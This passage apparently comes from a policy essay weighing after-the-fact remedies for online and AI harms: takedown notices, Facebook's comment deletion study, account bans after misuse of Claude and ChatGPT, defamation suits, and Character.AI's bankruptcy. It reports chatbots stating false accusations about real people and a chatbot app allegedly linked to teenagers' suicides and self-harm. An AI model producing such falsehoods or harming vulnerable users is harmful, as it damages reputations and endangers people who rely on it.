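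Some false notices are deliberate. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes someone using a false copyright claim to take down a news story about a search-marketing firm. The story came back, but the sender had suppressed it for a while. Because the recipient has to go through a slow process to restore the material, even a weak claim can keep a story offline while it is news.

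In 2023, the research group The Future of Free Speech followed comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks. Its counts, which Truong and colleagues reproduce, show that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were legal. On YouTube in Germany, 11.5% of all comments disappeared, and nearly 99% of those were legal.

But the count includes comments that people deleted themselves, as well as lawful insults and spam that platforms and page owners removed under their own rules. The figures show that a great deal of lawful speech disappears after publication, but not how much of it was removed because of a complaint or a legal threat. Germany had the highest share of legal comments among the missing ones on both sites, and also had a law with short deadlines and large fines. That fits collateral censorship, in which an intermediary suppresses speech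 to protect itself from liability, but three countries are too few to test that explanation.

France tried to go further with a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content. Its Constitutional Council struck the law down in 2020, partly because the deadline left no time to wait for a judge. A deadline short enough to limit a post's spread can therefore be too short for anyone to decide properly whether the post is illegal. The Take It Down Act largely avoids this problem because it covers one fairly recognisable kind of image. However, it provides no procedure for the person who posted an image to object, and it protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, so a platform that doubts a complaint has little reason to refuse it.

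### Whether deletion discourages the next offence

A remedy that comes too late for one victim can still protect the next if it changes people's behaviour. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), the best large study of this effect, analysed 412 million comments that American adults wrote on Facebook between June and August 2022.

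Facebook's software scored each comment for the likelihood that it incited violence. It hid comments that scored above one cut-off, so that readers saw them only if they changed a setting. It deleted comments that scored above a higher cut-off and warned whoever had posted them. Comments just below either cut-off are much like those just above it, so the researchers could compare what happened next almost as if Facebook had chosen at random which comments to hide or delete.

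In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one led to about 0.95 fewer later comments that Facebook hid or deleted (with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 1.6). Similar threads just below the cut-off for deletion had about 1.5 such comments, so the reduction was nearly two-thirds. The effect was nearly as large when the original author's comments were excluded. Other people could not see that Facebook had deleted anything, so they weren't afraid of the same treatment. They probably behaved better because they had no threatening comment to reply to.

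The short threads also lost about 13 of roughly 28 comments of all kinds. Fewer than one of those 13 would have broken the rules badly enough for Facebook to act. Some of the rest would presumably have been part of a quarrel, but others may have been ordinary conversation.

People whose comments were deleted also broke the rules less often afterward. Among those with no recent violations, the number of rule-breaking comments in the next week fell by about half. They also wrote about a third fewer comments overall that week. That drop was no longer statistically significant after three weeks, but the reduction in rule-breaking lasted at least four. People who had broken the rules before and were suspended for a day improved by a similar amount. In longer threads, deletion had no significant effect.

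Hiding comments had no significant effect on anybody's later behaviour either. One possible explanation is that authors get no warning when their comments are hidden, so they learn nothing from it. Another is that comments near the cut-off for hiding were milder than those near the cut-off for deletion. The study can't separate the two. It also compares deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing, because software would have hidden most of the comments just below the deletion cut-off.

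The study is better evidence for giving notice than for correcting harm afterward. The software deleted these comments immediately, often before anyone could read them, so it worked much like a filter that tells people when it has blocked them. The commenters it affected had also lost their temper in public and could easily stop, while someone planning a theft or an attack has a stronger reason to continue.

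### Account bans and checks after the event

AI companies look for people who misuse their models by reviewing patterns of use after the models have responded. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. It banned the accounts and then built a classifier to recognise similar activity. Monitoring afterward can improve the filters that block requests in advance. In this case it also warned others, but it did nothing for the organisations whose data had already been stolen.

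In another case, Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to break into computer networks. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and told the organisations affected. By then the group had attacked about 30 targets and succeeded against a few. This response was much faster than a criminal trial, and the bans probably prevented further break-ins, but they did not undo the theft of information already taken.

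More basically, a ban may not stop the user from doing harm. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over violent conversations with ChatGPT but did not tell the police, because it saw no imminent threat. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later found that the killer had opened a second account. The ban alone clearly had little effect, though nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the murders.

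Someone who loses an account can also switch to another company, or to a model they can download and run themselves, where no company monitors them or can ban them. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the accounts they have banned, but don't report how many of those users came back or how many people gave up a plan for fear of a ban. Their reports therefore show that monitoring finds some offenders, but not whether it deters anyone.

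### What people have won from AI companies

Few people have won a judgment for damages over a chatbot's output. The clearest ruling is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it produced the false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist doubted the claim, checked it, and never published it.

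The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had shown him warnings that it could be wrong. Walters had also not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and he admitted that the answer had caused him no actual loss. The decision suits those facts, because a false statement that one person reads and disbelieves does almost no damage. The decision would be much less convincing if an employer had believed the same answer about a job applicant and rejected the applicant, who might never find out why.

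Other defamation suits have ended without a ruling on who should pay. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft, alleging that Bing's AI search confused him with a convicted terrorist who had a similar name, and a Maryland court sent the case to private arbitration in 2024. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in AI. According to his complaint, Meta had known about the error for months, and a version of the accusation reappeared in its voice assistant after the company first tried to fix it. Correcting a model is therefore less reliable than correcting a newspaper's website.

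Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that the First Amendment leaves room for defamation suits like these but would defeat most suits over physical injury. A claim that a chatbot's words drove someone to suicide depends on the content of those words, so in his view a court should apply the strictest level of review, and the family would probably lose. His argument is weaker against a claim that the company failed to check a child's age, because a jury could decide much of that claim without judging any message.

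No appeals court has had to choose. Character.AI and Google, which had hired the start-up's founders and licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Megan Garcia and with families in several other states. Garcia's case had survived the company's free speech defence at an early stage. The families presumably got money sooner than they would have through a trial, and avoided the risk that a higher court would agree with Lyons. But the terms are confidential, so other victims can't cite the amount and other companies can't see what failing to take care might cost them.

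### Whether a victim can collect

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy nine months after agreeing to settle. Families had sued, saying their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the app (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It listed more than 200 creditors and others with an interest in the case.

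A bankruptcy filing of this kind automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first, followed by the lawyers and others who run the case. Injured people usually rank behind them, alongside unpaid suppliers, and share whatever is left. A buyer can normally take over the business without its old debts.

The company said it had filed in order "to engage in value-maximizing transactions", which could include a sale. The amount injured people can collect from the company depends largely on how much such a deal raises. In an invented example, a sale brings in $30 million, secured lenders and the costs of the case take $10 million, and everyone else is owed $400 million. The remaining $20 million would pay five cents for each dollar owed, so a family with a $10 million judgment would get $500,000.

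The real victims may do better. Families who received their settlement money in the spring can probably keep it, because a bankruptcy court can normally recover only ordinary payments made in the 90 days before the filing. Insurance may cover some claims. Google can pay any judgment a court might enter against it, and its part in the January settlements may have been worth more to the families than Character.AI's. People who discover an injury next year are in the worst position, because the only company they can sue may have no money.

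Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the bankruptcy filing, state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and the privacy of users' chats. They reserved the right to object but did not oppose a particular sale. If they succeed, future users will be safer, but injured families won't be able to collect any more money.

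Shavell's concern about defendants who cannot pay applies even to harms much smaller than a catastrophe. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, yet it may be unable to pay damages for a few deaths. A state could reduce the problem by requiring AI companies to carry insurance, as it does with drivers. Insurers would then charge careless companies more, which would restore some of the incentive to be careful that a nearly insolvent company lacks.

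### Which harms can be put right

Later remedies work best on a false statement like the one about Walters. The person who read it could check it, OpenAI could correct the model, and a court could have awarded damages if the statement had lost Walters a contract. In such a case, *r* is close to 1. But *r* falls as more people read the accusation, because a correction rarely reaches all of them, and it falls further if the victim never learns of the accusation. A mistaken refund promise or a payment that a bank can reverse is also easy to put right if somebody notices in time.

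The harm from fake intimate images is much harder to stop or repair after the fact. Fast removal can prevent a good part of the spread, and the prospect of prison may deter some people who would otherwise treat the images as a joke. But if an image spread as fast as the #climatescam tweets, a platform that took the full 48 hours to remove it would prevent only about a quarter of the later posts, even if the victim complained immediately. By then the first few hundred viewers would have seen the image, and compensation can't undo that.

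A court can offer only money to the family of someone who has died, and Character.AI's creditors may not recover much. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for a weapon, there is no post to remove and perhaps no solvent defendant to sue. That leaves only the fear of punishment to prevent the attack, and it does little to deter a person who expects to die in it.
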